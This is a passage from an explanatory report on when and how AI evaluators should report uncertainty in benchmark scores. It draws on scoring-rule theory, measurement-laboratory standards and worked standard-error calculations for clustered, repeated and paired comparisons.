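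Tukey's argument also counts against attaching a probability to every statement. He thought science needed conclusions because it is highly decentralised, its members can no longer meet in one room to agree on what to do, and replacing conclusions would mean replanning "the entire fabric of science". Readers can use a conclusion without its own error bar if they know how strict the standard behind it is. A laboratory could therefore state once that it writes "below" only when the probability of being wrong is under 1%, and omit the figure from each claim that meets this standard. In practice, conclusions and decisions are hard to separate. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We’re Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the distinction clear as a description but couldn't turn it into a difference in method. Lakens notes that researchers often have to build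 on findings that nobody has firmly established.

### Accuracy as usefulness across many decisions

Supporters of the always-report view seem to value accuracy in general, apart from any particular decision. A result in statistics shows that, for a yes-or-no event, such accuracy can be read as average usefulness across decisions not yet specified.

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave a 0.19 probability of rain gets a penalty of 0.036 on a dry day and 0.656 on a wet one. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected grade by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse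 expected grade.

Leonard Savage described all such rules in 1971. As *Learning Against Nature* (2026) sets out his result, a rule is strictly proper if and only if there is a strictly convex function *G* such that someone who believes *p* and states *a* has an expected grade, with higher grades better, of

*G*(*a*) + (*p* − *a*)*G*′(*a*).

This is the height at *p* of the line that touches the curve *G* at *a*. A strictly convex curve lies above all its tangents except where they touch it, so the forecaster does best by choosing *a* = *p*. The gap at *p* between the curve and the tangent is the expected loss from stating *a* instead of *p*. For the Brier score, the gap is (*p* − *a*)².

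Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that every proper scoring rule, apart from a few degenerate ones, is a weighted average of the losses people would suffer by acting on the stated probability. Each person chooses between two actions, one better if the event happens and the other better if it doesn't. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. These four losses determine a cutoff and a stake. She should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is above the cutoff, 2/5, and the stake measures how much the choice matters to her. In the weighted average, each cutoff's weight reflects how many decisions have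 that cutoff and how large their stakes are.

In the AI example, the probability that the model's true rate exceeds 65% is 0.19. Suppose a reader with a cutoff of *q* loses 1 − *q* from a missed danger and *q* from needless defences. The bank's ratio of 20 to 1 gives it a cutoff of 1/21, or 0.048, so its losses are 20/21 and 1/21. If the developer writes "below the threshold" and the bank takes this to mean a probability of zero, it does nothing and has an expected loss of 0.19 × 20/21, or 0.181. If the developer publishes 0.19, the bank strengthens its defences and has an expected loss of 0.81 × 1/21, or 0.039. The flat claim therefore raises the bank's expected loss by 0.142, which is 0.19 minus its cutoff.

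The same subtraction works for every reader with a cutoff below 0.19, and readers with higher cutoffs lose nothing because they wouldn't have acted either way. If every cutoff from 0 to 1 is equally common, the average loss from the flat claim is the area of a triangle:

0.19² / 2 ≈ 0.018.

Calculating with the Brier score leads to the same result. The expected penalty is 0.190 for stating zero and 0.154 for stating 0.19, a difference of 0.036. With equal weights, the average loss is half the Brier score, so the difference in average loss is 0.018. An evaluator who makes a stated probability more accurate by this measure also makes it more useful to an average reader, without knowing what any reader will do.

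The size of the benefit still depends on who the readers are. Under equal weights, 81% of them lose nothing from the flat claim. But people who read reports on dangerous abilities probably worry much more about missed dangers than about needless precautions. If their cutoffs are spread evenly between 1% and 20%, meaning they consider a missed danger 4 to 99 times as bad as a needless precaution, the flat claim misleads about 95% of them. Their average loss is 0.085, nearly five times the loss under equal weights. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives much more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1. It assigns an infinite expected penalty to anyone who states a probability of zero for something that can happen. Levinstein thinks this goes too far for most purposes. A homeowner should care whether the chance of a fire this year is 1% or 0.01%, but has little reason to care whether it is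 one in a million or one in ten million.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose a compromise for systems that sort cases into two classes, such as patients who do or don't need treatment. They average the losses only over cutoffs that experts consider plausible. They also show that grading such a system by accuracy, its share of correct classifications, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Likewise, a report that gives only "above" or "below", whichever is more likely, suits only readers for whom the two mistakes are about equally bad. Flores and colleagues had a language model check 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. More than half the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, while the Brier and logarithmic scores were rare at all three.

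*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who doesn't know its readers' aims. It proves that doing well on one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, doesn't guarantee that every reader does well, but that calibration does. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. In the long run, every reader who trusts a calibrated forecaster does at least about as well as they would by relying on the event's overall frequency. A developer that attaches probabilities to its safety claims should therefore want to know how often its 80% claims turn out true. Unlike a weather forecaster, it often never finds out, because nobody observes a model's true success rate on all possible tasks. The best available check is usually a larger or better test later on.

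Levinstein describes work by the philosophers James Joyce, Richard Pettigrew and others that treats accuracy as the basic, or even the only, good for beliefs, whether or not anyone acts on them. Joyce showed that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some set that obeys those laws is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. The proof needs a strictly proper measure of inaccuracy, and defenders of pure accuracy have trouble explaining why only those measures are legitimate. The plain distance between belief and truth seems just as natural, but it gives absurd results. If someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball, giving each colour a probability of 1/3 produces a total error of 4/3, while giving all three a probability of zero produces a total error of only 1.

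Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to explain why people who expect to act on their beliefs, but don't yet know how, should measure inaccuracy with a strictly proper rule. Such a rule summarises their expected practical losses. On his account, accuracy matters even before anyone has a use for it, but its value ultimately comes from use. He also shows that the choice of rule can affect which evidence is worth gathering. Suppose a sports fan gives her team a 50% chance of having won. She can either find out who pitched, which would move her estimate to 25% or 75%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. Finding out who pitched is better by the Brier score, but the chance of learning the result is better by the logarithmic score.

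These arguments support the always-report view less than they might seem to. Joyce's argument is about what a person should believe, and an evaluator who calculates the 3.4 points without publishing them has beliefs just as accurate as one who publishes them. Levinstein's is close to the decision-dependent view. In his version of the theorem, cutoffs at which the person is certain never to face a decision have no weight, so accuracy in that range has no value. An evaluator with a single reader and a known decision could use this to justify leaving out the uncertainty. But evaluators who publish openly can rarely be so certain about their readers' decisions, so for them the two views recommend much the same thing.

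### Pooling, selective omission and false certainty

Readers also combine results. Suppose one laboratory finds that a model solves 62% of 200 tasks, and another finds that it solves 72% of 50 tasks of the same kind. The simple average is 67%, above the 65% limit. Weighting by the number of tasks gives 160 successes in 250, or 64%, below the limit. But if the first laboratory's tasks were 20 problems in ten versions each, its score has the larger standard error, about 11 points compared with 6 for the second. A reader who uses the usual method, weighting each score by the inverse of its squared standard error, then gets 69%. Anyone pooling the results therefore needs the standard errors, which can't be calculated from the scores and the numbers of tasks alone.

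Optional reporting also raises a problem of honesty, because the person who decides whether an interval is relevant often has an interest in the answer. Suppose developers test models on 200 tasks and publish a 95% interval only when all of it lies below the 65% limit. They would publish an interval for about 31% of tests on a model with a true rate of 60%, and about 1% of tests on a model with a true rate of 66%. Readers would see intervals almost exclusively on reassuring results, and might believe that such tests usually give clear answers.

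Readers who knew about this practice could treat a missing interval as bad news, which would give developers with good results a reason to publish theirs. But when only about one benchmark paper in six reports any statistics, a missing interval isn't suspicious, because it may be that nobody calculated it. A general duty to report makes omissions visible. So would a narrower rule that the developer fixes before seeing the results, such as publishing the interval whenever a score falls within 15 points of a threshold. The danger of selective omission is therefore a reason not to decide case by case, but it doesn't show that every score needs an interval. Under either rule, a developer could still choose the method that gives the narrowest interval, unless outsiders can repeat the calculation.

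In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski criticises a related habit in his own field, which he calls "incredible certitude". Economists who analyse public policy routinely give exact predictions and seldom express uncertainty, although the predictions often rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. Policy makers who believe these predictions won't see the value of further research, or of strategies that allow for ignorance, such as trying several policies at once. In April 2026 Manski made the same complaint about both sides of the climate debate, according to Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026).

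In one form of the problem, which Manski calls "dueling certitudes", people make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. In AI evaluation, one tester might give a model an hour for each task and report that it is below a threshold, while another gives it eight hours and reports that it is above. Ordinary error bars wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about how to run the test. If the first tester measured 62% and thinks extra time could raise the score by up to 10 points, then by Manski's criticism the tester should report a range of 62% to 72%, even before accounting for the sample of tasks. A narrow interval around 62% could make the false certainty worse by suggesting that the tester had dealt with the uncertainty.

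### What has to be published

The standard error for a single run costs almost nothing to calculate, but measuring how much a model's results vary between runs can be expensive. If each attempt at a task costs $20, one run of 200 tasks costs $4,000 and five runs cost $20,000. The decision-dependent view is convincing here. An evaluator shouldn't pay for extra runs just to complete a table, and can instead state that the published error leaves out variation between runs.

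Uncertainty estimates can clutter a report even when they take no extra work to produce. A report that compares 12 models on 25 tests contains 300 scores, and printing both ends of every interval adds 600 numbers. Readers have limited attention, and a warning that some test questions leaked into the training data may matter far more than any of those numbers. But a report can usually cover random error briefly. If every test has at least 200 independent items marked right or wrong, one sentence stating that no standard error exceeds 3.6 points can replace all 600 numbers, and an online table can list the individual intervals.

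The evaluator can also publish item-level data, meaning the result on each task, with labels for repeated runs and groups of related tasks. This is better for pooling than a printed interval. It lets other researchers correct for grouped tasks, find tasks that two tests share and check the developer's method. It also guards against selective omission if the developer releases the data for every test. A developer that keeps its tasks secret, so that they don't leak into training data or help attackers, can still release the results under anonymous labels. If it won't, it should print the standard error, because outsiders can't reconstruct it.

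Item-level data are not enough for yes-or-no claims. Few people who act on the words "below the threshold" will download a file and calculate a probability, and the bank in the example may not employ anyone who could. By Jeffrey's argument, the author must therefore put the probability, or at least the score with its standard error, next to the claim. The text must also address Manski's criticism, because a file of right and wrong answers doesn't show how the model would have done with more time or better tools. For a score with no claim attached, the number of independent items is often enough, since readers can use it to calculate the crude bound on the standard error.

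## What existing rules require and how far evaluators follow them

Measurement laboratories have long had rules for when to report uncertainty, and these depend on how people will use a result. A laboratory that calibrates instruments must always state the uncertainty of its results, while one that tests products or samples must state it only under certain conditions. AI evaluators mostly have voluntary guidance, and few follow it.

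### Calibration certificates and test reports

NIST's *Statements of Uncertainty Associated with Measurement Results* sets the strictest rule, which applies to NIST's own staff and covers every measurement result the institute produces. Authors must express each source of uncertainty as a standard deviation, combine the sources by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and normally double the total to get a range that very probably contains the true value. They must also list the sources and explain how they estimated each one. Exceptions apply only to the method. Authors may use another valid technique, or depart from the procedure if an outside agreement requires it, but they must document what they did and why. Drafts submitted for internal review must include the uncertainty statement, and editorial boards are responsible for checking that it reaches the published version.

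Laboratories in other fields can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. *Reporting Measurement Uncertainty*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, explains that calibration laboratories must always report uncertainty on their certificates, while testing laboratories "have a choice".

ILAC (2021), the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories, describes the clause on reporting uncertainty as a strict requirement. Where readers need the uncertainty to interpret a test result, the report must include it if it is relevant to the validity or use of the result, if the customer asks for it, or if it affects whether the result meets a specification limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a laboratory may have to report the uncertainty even if the customer doesn't ask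 for it. If the clause applied to the developer with 124 successes in 200 tasks, the developer would have to report the uncertainty when the limit was 65%, because that limit falls within the 95% interval of 55% to 69%. If the limit was 90%, it could leave the interval out unless the customer asked for it or it was relevant to the validity or use of the result.

The stricter rule for calibration makes sense because other people build on the result. A calibration laboratory compares an instrument with a more accurate reference, and the owner then uses the instrument for measurements the laboratory knows nothing about. Suppose a laboratory calibrates a thermometer with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 °C, and a food company's own readings with it have a standard uncertainty of 0.4 °C. The company's combined uncertainty is

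√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 °C.

If the certificate omitted the 0.3, the company would state an uncertainty of 0.4 °C, and anyone who relied on its readings would repeat the mistake. UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty in Testing* (2022), from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, lists calibration certificates as a standard source for uncertainty calculations. In testing, a laboratory more often answers one client's question, such as whether a water sample meets a legal limit, and it can ask the client how the answer will be used.

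Even for tests, ILAC favours reporting the uncertainty routinely when the customer hasn't asked for it and the laboratory can't be sure how people will use the result. One reason is that the laboratory then doesn't have to decide case by case whether readers need the figure. If a laboratory doesn't report the uncertainty routinely, ILAC wants the accreditation body to assess how it decides when to report it. A laboratory may therefore omit the uncertainty, but it needs a general policy for doing so, which also limits selective omission.

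### Estimating uncertainty without publishing it

ISO/IEC 17025 treats evaluating uncertainty and reporting it as separate duties, and the three conditions apply only to reporting. UKAS explains this distinction but also writes that a result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty. These positions are compatible if a laboratory can keep the statement in its files instead of putting it in the report. UKAS asks laboratories to make their methods of calculating uncertainty available "either in the report or in the records of the test". In effect, accredited testing laboratories follow the intermediate view.

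According to UKAS, even an unpublished estimate can show a laboratory which parts of a test need improvement and help to establish that the method works. The estimate can start out rough. UKAS suggests ignoring any source of uncertainty that is no more than a fifth as large as the largest one. In the AI example, the choice of tasks contributes 3.4 points, so the developer could ignore any source that contributes less than about 0.7. Including a source of that size would raise the total only to about 3.5.

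UKAS accepts that a laboratory meets the requirement without making its own estimate if it follows a published test method that already limits the main sources of uncertainty and prescribes how to present the results. The maintainers of an AI benchmark could save evaluators some of this work by publishing the crude bound on the standard error, which is the same for every model. They couldn't give one figure for random variation between runs, because some models are much more consistent than others.

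Some tests produce a category, such as a colour or a position on the Beaufort wind scale, instead of a quantity. UKAS notes that the strict concept of measurement uncertainty doesn't readily apply to these "qualitative" tests, although a laboratory may still have to measure the conditions under which it performs them. ILAC suggests stating the probability of a false positive or a false negative instead. But if a laboratory gets a pass-or-fail result by measuring a quantity and comparing it with a limit, ILAC says the laboratory should still evaluate the uncertainty of that quantity.

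An AI evaluation usually contains both kinds of result. A grading program's verdict on one response is qualitative, so its error rates matter. If the program passes 5% of failed attempts and never fails a successful one, a score of 62% corresponds to a true success rate of about 60%, but a score of 6% corresponds to a true rate of only about 1%. In the second case, roughly 10 of the 12 passes in 200 tasks would be grading mistakes. But the claim that a model is "below the threshold" comes from comparing a measured score with a limit. By ILAC's reasoning, the evaluator must therefore estimate the score's uncertainty, even if it publishes only the yes-or-no answer.

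### Which laboratory rule fits an AI evaluation

A published AI evaluation score is often used more like a calibration result, even though the evaluation is called a test. Other researchers combine the score with scores from other benchmarks, compare later models with it and cite it in safety arguments that its author never sees.

The resemblance is closest for human baselines, which measure how well people do on the same items. Suppose people score 52% on a benchmark with a standard error of 5 points, and a model scores 62% with a standard error of 3.4. The model leads by 10 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 6, so the lead is only about 1.7 standard errors and its 95% interval includes zero. A researcher who had only the 52% and treated it as exact would calculate a lead of 2.9 standard errors and conclude that the model had clearly beaten people. Researchers who later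 used the same baseline in this way would repeat the mistake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that baselines be statistically robust.

Other evaluations are more like an ordinary test. A company might hire an evaluator to find out whether a model answers its customers' questions well enough to replace an existing system. The evaluator knows the client, the use and probably the score the client needs, so it can apply the three conditions for test reports and leave out an interval that couldn't matter.

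For published scores, it makes little practical difference whether the developer's report counts as a calibration certificate or a test report. A calibration certificate must include the uncertainty. ILAC recommends routinely including it in a test report when the issuer can't know how the results will be used, and a developer can't know this for most readers of published scores.

### Guidance for AI evaluators

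Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, must state in a checklist whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. According to the guidelines, they should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also explain which source of variation the error bars represent and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. For the developer's 200 tasks, the standard deviation of the individual results is 49 points and the standard error of the score is 3.4, so a reader who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of 14.

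Authors fill in the checklist themselves, and some treat the question about error bars as a matter of presentation. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines a flaw that accumulates as language models write longer texts, and whether it shrinks in larger models. Cao and colleagues answered "NA", which the guidelines reserve for papers without experiments. They explained that they had included error bars where these made sense, but left them out where they did not or where they "would clutter the plots visually".

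This is a reasonable defence for some of the plots. Cao and colleagues used 5,000 examples in each setting, so the random error in each plotted average was probably small. But their main finding concerns the slope of a line fitted through only three to seven models of different sizes. The slope's uncertainty depends heavily on that small number of models, and using 5,000 examples per model can't remove it. They could also report an interval for the slope in a sentence or a table, without cluttering a plot. One paper doesn't show how common this answer is, but it shows how easily authors can interpret the question as being about graphics.

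NIST is more lenient with AI evaluators than with its own laboratories. On January 30, 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2) for public comment. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). In July 2026, the International Network's guidance still referred readers to the January draft.

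NIST's draft AI 800-2 includes a practice on statistical analysis and uncertainty. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST identifies two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's responses and the choice of test items. NIST also warns that the analysis may leave out other factors, such as prompt format, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for estimating the two sources of variation.

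The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. They point out that a score can't distinguish a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Suppose two models each solve 62% of 200 tasks in a single run. The first would solve the same 124 tasks every time, while the second has a 62% chance of solving any given task. Both have a standard error of 3.4 points. If an attacker can try each task five times, the first model still solves 62% of them, but the second solves more than 99%. An evaluator could therefore follow a rule that requires an error bar without reporting how much repeated attempts help an attacker, which is what matters most to a defender.

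The Princeton researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times. Scores rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but consistency and other measures of reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. Because repeated runs are expensive, the International Network asks evaluators to balance the number of items and trials against their budget. It still considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

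Canada's guidance is closest to the always-report view. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". The post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Even if the second model got the same 83 right plus four more, all four differences would favor the same model by chance one time in eight if the two models were equally good.

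ISED overstates what the interval provides by describing it as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with different but similar questions. The original and repeated scores both contain random error, so the repeated score would fall inside the original 95% interval only about five times in six. An evaluator who wants to predict the next score needs a wider range.

ISED also asks evaluators to disclose a test's limitations, their relationship with the developer and how far people checked any automated grading. It wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, and accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous test questions or methods of attack. These exceptions rarely justify withholding an interval. Publishing a score of "62%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 69%" does not reveal those questions or methods.

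Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means that the result is correct under the conditions of the test, and external validity means that it carries over to the real world. A developer can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without some idea of how much a score changes when somebody repeats the evaluation, but demonstrating external validity requires other evidence.

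Evaluators have less guidance for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something compared with, say, an internet search. The International Network excludes these studies from its guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a consultation on a first draft about them, which opened on November 24, 2026, with comments due by February 22. Sampling error is often a bigger problem in uplift studies than in automated tests, because recruiting another 100 people costs far more than running another 100 test items.

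### What evaluators publish in practice

About five in six benchmark papers report no statistics, and published results often lack even the information readers would need to estimate the uncertainty themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields the researchers looked for were filled in.

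Where a developer and an independent evaluator had both reported a result, the independent evaluators' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Some of these gaps may be exaggerated, because Reuel and colleagues took the results from a shared repository, and a contributor may not have copied a setting that the developer had published elsewhere. The 10.7% also depends on how many fields they chose to include.

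Evaluators may leave out information because documenting it takes work. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms and checklists duplicate effort and that evaluators have never widely adopted them. Their own system fills in most fields automatically from existing records. A basic standard error is especially easy to automate because evaluation software already has the result for every item. Automation helps less with the judgments NIST requires of its own staff, such as deciding which sources of uncertainty matter and estimating those that can't be calculated from repeated runs.

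Weak enforcement is another likely reason. An accredited laboratory has to satisfy outside assessors and a NIST author has to satisfy an editorial board, but a company that posts a score on its own website usually faces no comparable check. The readers who could complain also want different information. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists and found that the information they considered essential varied with their role.

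An error bar alone wouldn't fix the largest discrepancies. Where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The choice of test items can't explain much of this if the organisations used the same benchmark, so the likelier causes are different settings, different grading and variation between runs. UKAS notes that comparisons between laboratories sometimes reveal systematic errors that nobody had recognised. AI evaluators can rarely make such comparisons, because only one party reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

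## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

An evaluator first has to decide what the score is meant to estimate, because the standard error depends on it. If a model succeeds on 124 of 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points when the score is used to estimate generalized accuracy. It is smaller when the score is used to estimate benchmark accuracy, by an amount that depends on how consistently the model solves each task.

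### Benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy

Suppose the model would always solve 80 of the 200 tasks, would never solve 32, and has an even chance on each of the other 88. Its expected score is 62%. If the developer repeats the test, only those 88 results can change. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the average over all 200 tasks is 0.11, and the standard error for benchmark accuracy is

√(0.11 / 200) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points.

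A new set of 200 tasks might also contain more or fewer tasks that the model always solves, which adds about 0.126 to the variance per task. The total variance per task is then 0.236, or 0.62 × 0.38, which gives the standard error of 3.4 points.

The usual formula therefore covers both kinds of variation, even though it needs only one run. It misses only changes that shift a whole run at once, such as an update to the software that serves the model. NIST's *New Report*, which announces its publication AI 800-3, points out that the formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

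In AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, a second model might always solve 88 of the 200 tasks, never solve 24, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 88, for an expected score of 66%. The developer runs each model five times, and both happen to get exactly their expected scores.

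| | Standard error of the 4-point lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.5 points | 1.1 to 6.9 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.8 points | −3.4 to 11.4 points |

The second model is almost certainly better at these 200 tasks, but it could easily be worse at tasks of this kind in general. The interval in the second row is calculated as if the two models' results on each task were unrelated. If both models tend to do worse on the same tasks, a paired comparison, described below, would narrow it.

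Two tests with the same score can differ in where the variation comes from. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other has logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their success varied more between table questions. Repeated runs should therefore improve the score's precision more on the logic task.

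### The fixed-test objection

Some evaluators object that a benchmark score has no sampling error to report, because the benchmark is a fixed list of items and the model attempted all of them.

The objection is right about the choice of items if the reader cares only about those items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. Similarly, a company that wants a model to process one particular archive of 200 contracts cares only about those contracts, so 2.3 points is the right standard error for that company.

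Even then, scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must repair real software. They tested three open-weight models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times. For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who changed nothing and ran the test again could therefore report an improvement of several points.

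DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, averaged 34.4% with one of the agent programs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score on 500 items. Squaring the two figures shows that about half the variance came from the runs and half from the choice of items. The fixed-test objection applies only to the half that came from the choice of items.

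Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation between runs. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests still cause differences, although in theory the model should give the same response every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at zero as at the normal settings. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variation, because doing so can change the thing the evaluator wants to measure. With the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller also shows that a lower temperature can turn variation between runs, which an evaluator can average away, into variation between items, which they can't. If a model's chance of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the variance between items is 1/12. At a temperature of zero, the model always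 gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 100% and the variance between items triples to 1/4.

Most readers want generalized accuracy, so the choice of questions matters to them. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way on every run. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. The second did better on this test, but the choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so the result is very weak evidence that the second model knows more.

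A better criticism is that evaluators rarely draw items at random from a larger set. In practice, Miller's unseen population can only mean the items that the same people might have produced by the same method. An interval for generalized accuracy accounts for chance in which items they produced, but not for the possibility that their method produces tasks unlike those in real use.

### Items that come in groups

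Much of the later work on evaluation statistics builds on Miller's paper, which took standard methods from other sciences and applied them to language models. Many tests break the independence that the basic standard error requires, by asking several questions about one passage of text or by repeating a problem with different names and numbers. For these tests Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

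√(SE² + *C* / *n*²).

SE is the ordinary standard error and *n* is the number of items. To calculate *C*, the analyst takes every ordered pair of different items in the same group, multiplies the two scores' differences from the average, and adds up the products. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

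Miller calculated the standard error for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without accounting for groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a multilingual mathematics test it nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether the groups matter just from knowing that a test has them.

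A simpler formula from survey statistics helps with planning. If each group has *m* items and the correlation between items in the same group is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated the correlation *ρ* at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a test that creates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. With that correlation, a 200-task test with ten versions each of 20 problems would have a standard error of about 9.5 points instead of 3.4. Qiu also measured the effect directly by repeatedly drawing 100 problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval, which did not account for the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

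Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. For the typical system, differences between projects accounted for about 3% of the variance. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random.

Methods that use only the test's own data to estimate how much groups differ need a fair number of groups. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, redraws whole groups from the data thousands of times and records how much the score changes. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time when Qiu used ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project they never did, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates *ρ* from other data, such as published results for earlier systems, and widens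 the ordinary interval by the factor above. The widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time for ordinary scores, but as little as 76% of the time for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

### Running each item several times

An evaluator can also reduce the error by running each item *K* times and averaging the results. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the score is then

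(*V* + *W* / *K*) / *n*.

*V* is the variance in the model's chance of success between items, and *W* is the average variance of repeated results on the same item. For the model with 88 uncertain tasks, *V* is 0.126 and *W* is 0.11. Five runs reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy from 3.4 points to 2.7. More runs cannot reduce it below 2.5, because they don't reduce *V*. Of the two variances, only *W* affects the standard error for benchmark accuracy, which five runs reduce from 2.3 points to 1.0.

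The evaluator must first average the runs for each item, then calculate the standard error across the 200 averages. Treating the 1,000 results as independent items would give a standard error of 1.5 points, which is far too small for generalized accuracy.

With a fixed number of attempts, new items are better than repeated ones for estimating generalized accuracy. A thousand different items, run once each, would give a standard error of 1.5 points. But good items can be expensive to make. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. An evaluator who can't afford more items can only repeat the existing ones.

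Two shortcuts can reduce the number of runs needed. If a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability it gives to the correct answer as the item's score. This sets *W* to zero in a single run, but it doesn't work for models that reason at length or for agents. The second shortcut is to estimate the variation between runs by calculating the variance for each item and averaging, which Wang recommends over the common practice of comparing the total scores of a few runs. This gives a much more precise estimate from the same data. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the per-item estimate.

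### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. This removes much of the error that comes from choosing the items, because a hard set of items lowers both scores. Miller calls the gain in precision "free".

Suppose a second model solves 138 of the developer's 200 tasks, or 69%, a lead of 7 points over the first. If the developer had only the two totals, it would combine the two standard errors:

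√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 95% interval for the lead would run from about −2 to 16 points, so the models might be equally good.

Now suppose the developer looks at the individual tasks and finds that both models solved 114, only the second solved 24, only the first solved 10, and neither solved 52. The 166 tasks with the same result for both models don't contribute to the lead. If *b* is the number that only the second model solved and *c* the number that only the first solved, the standard error of the difference is

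√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(34 − 14² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

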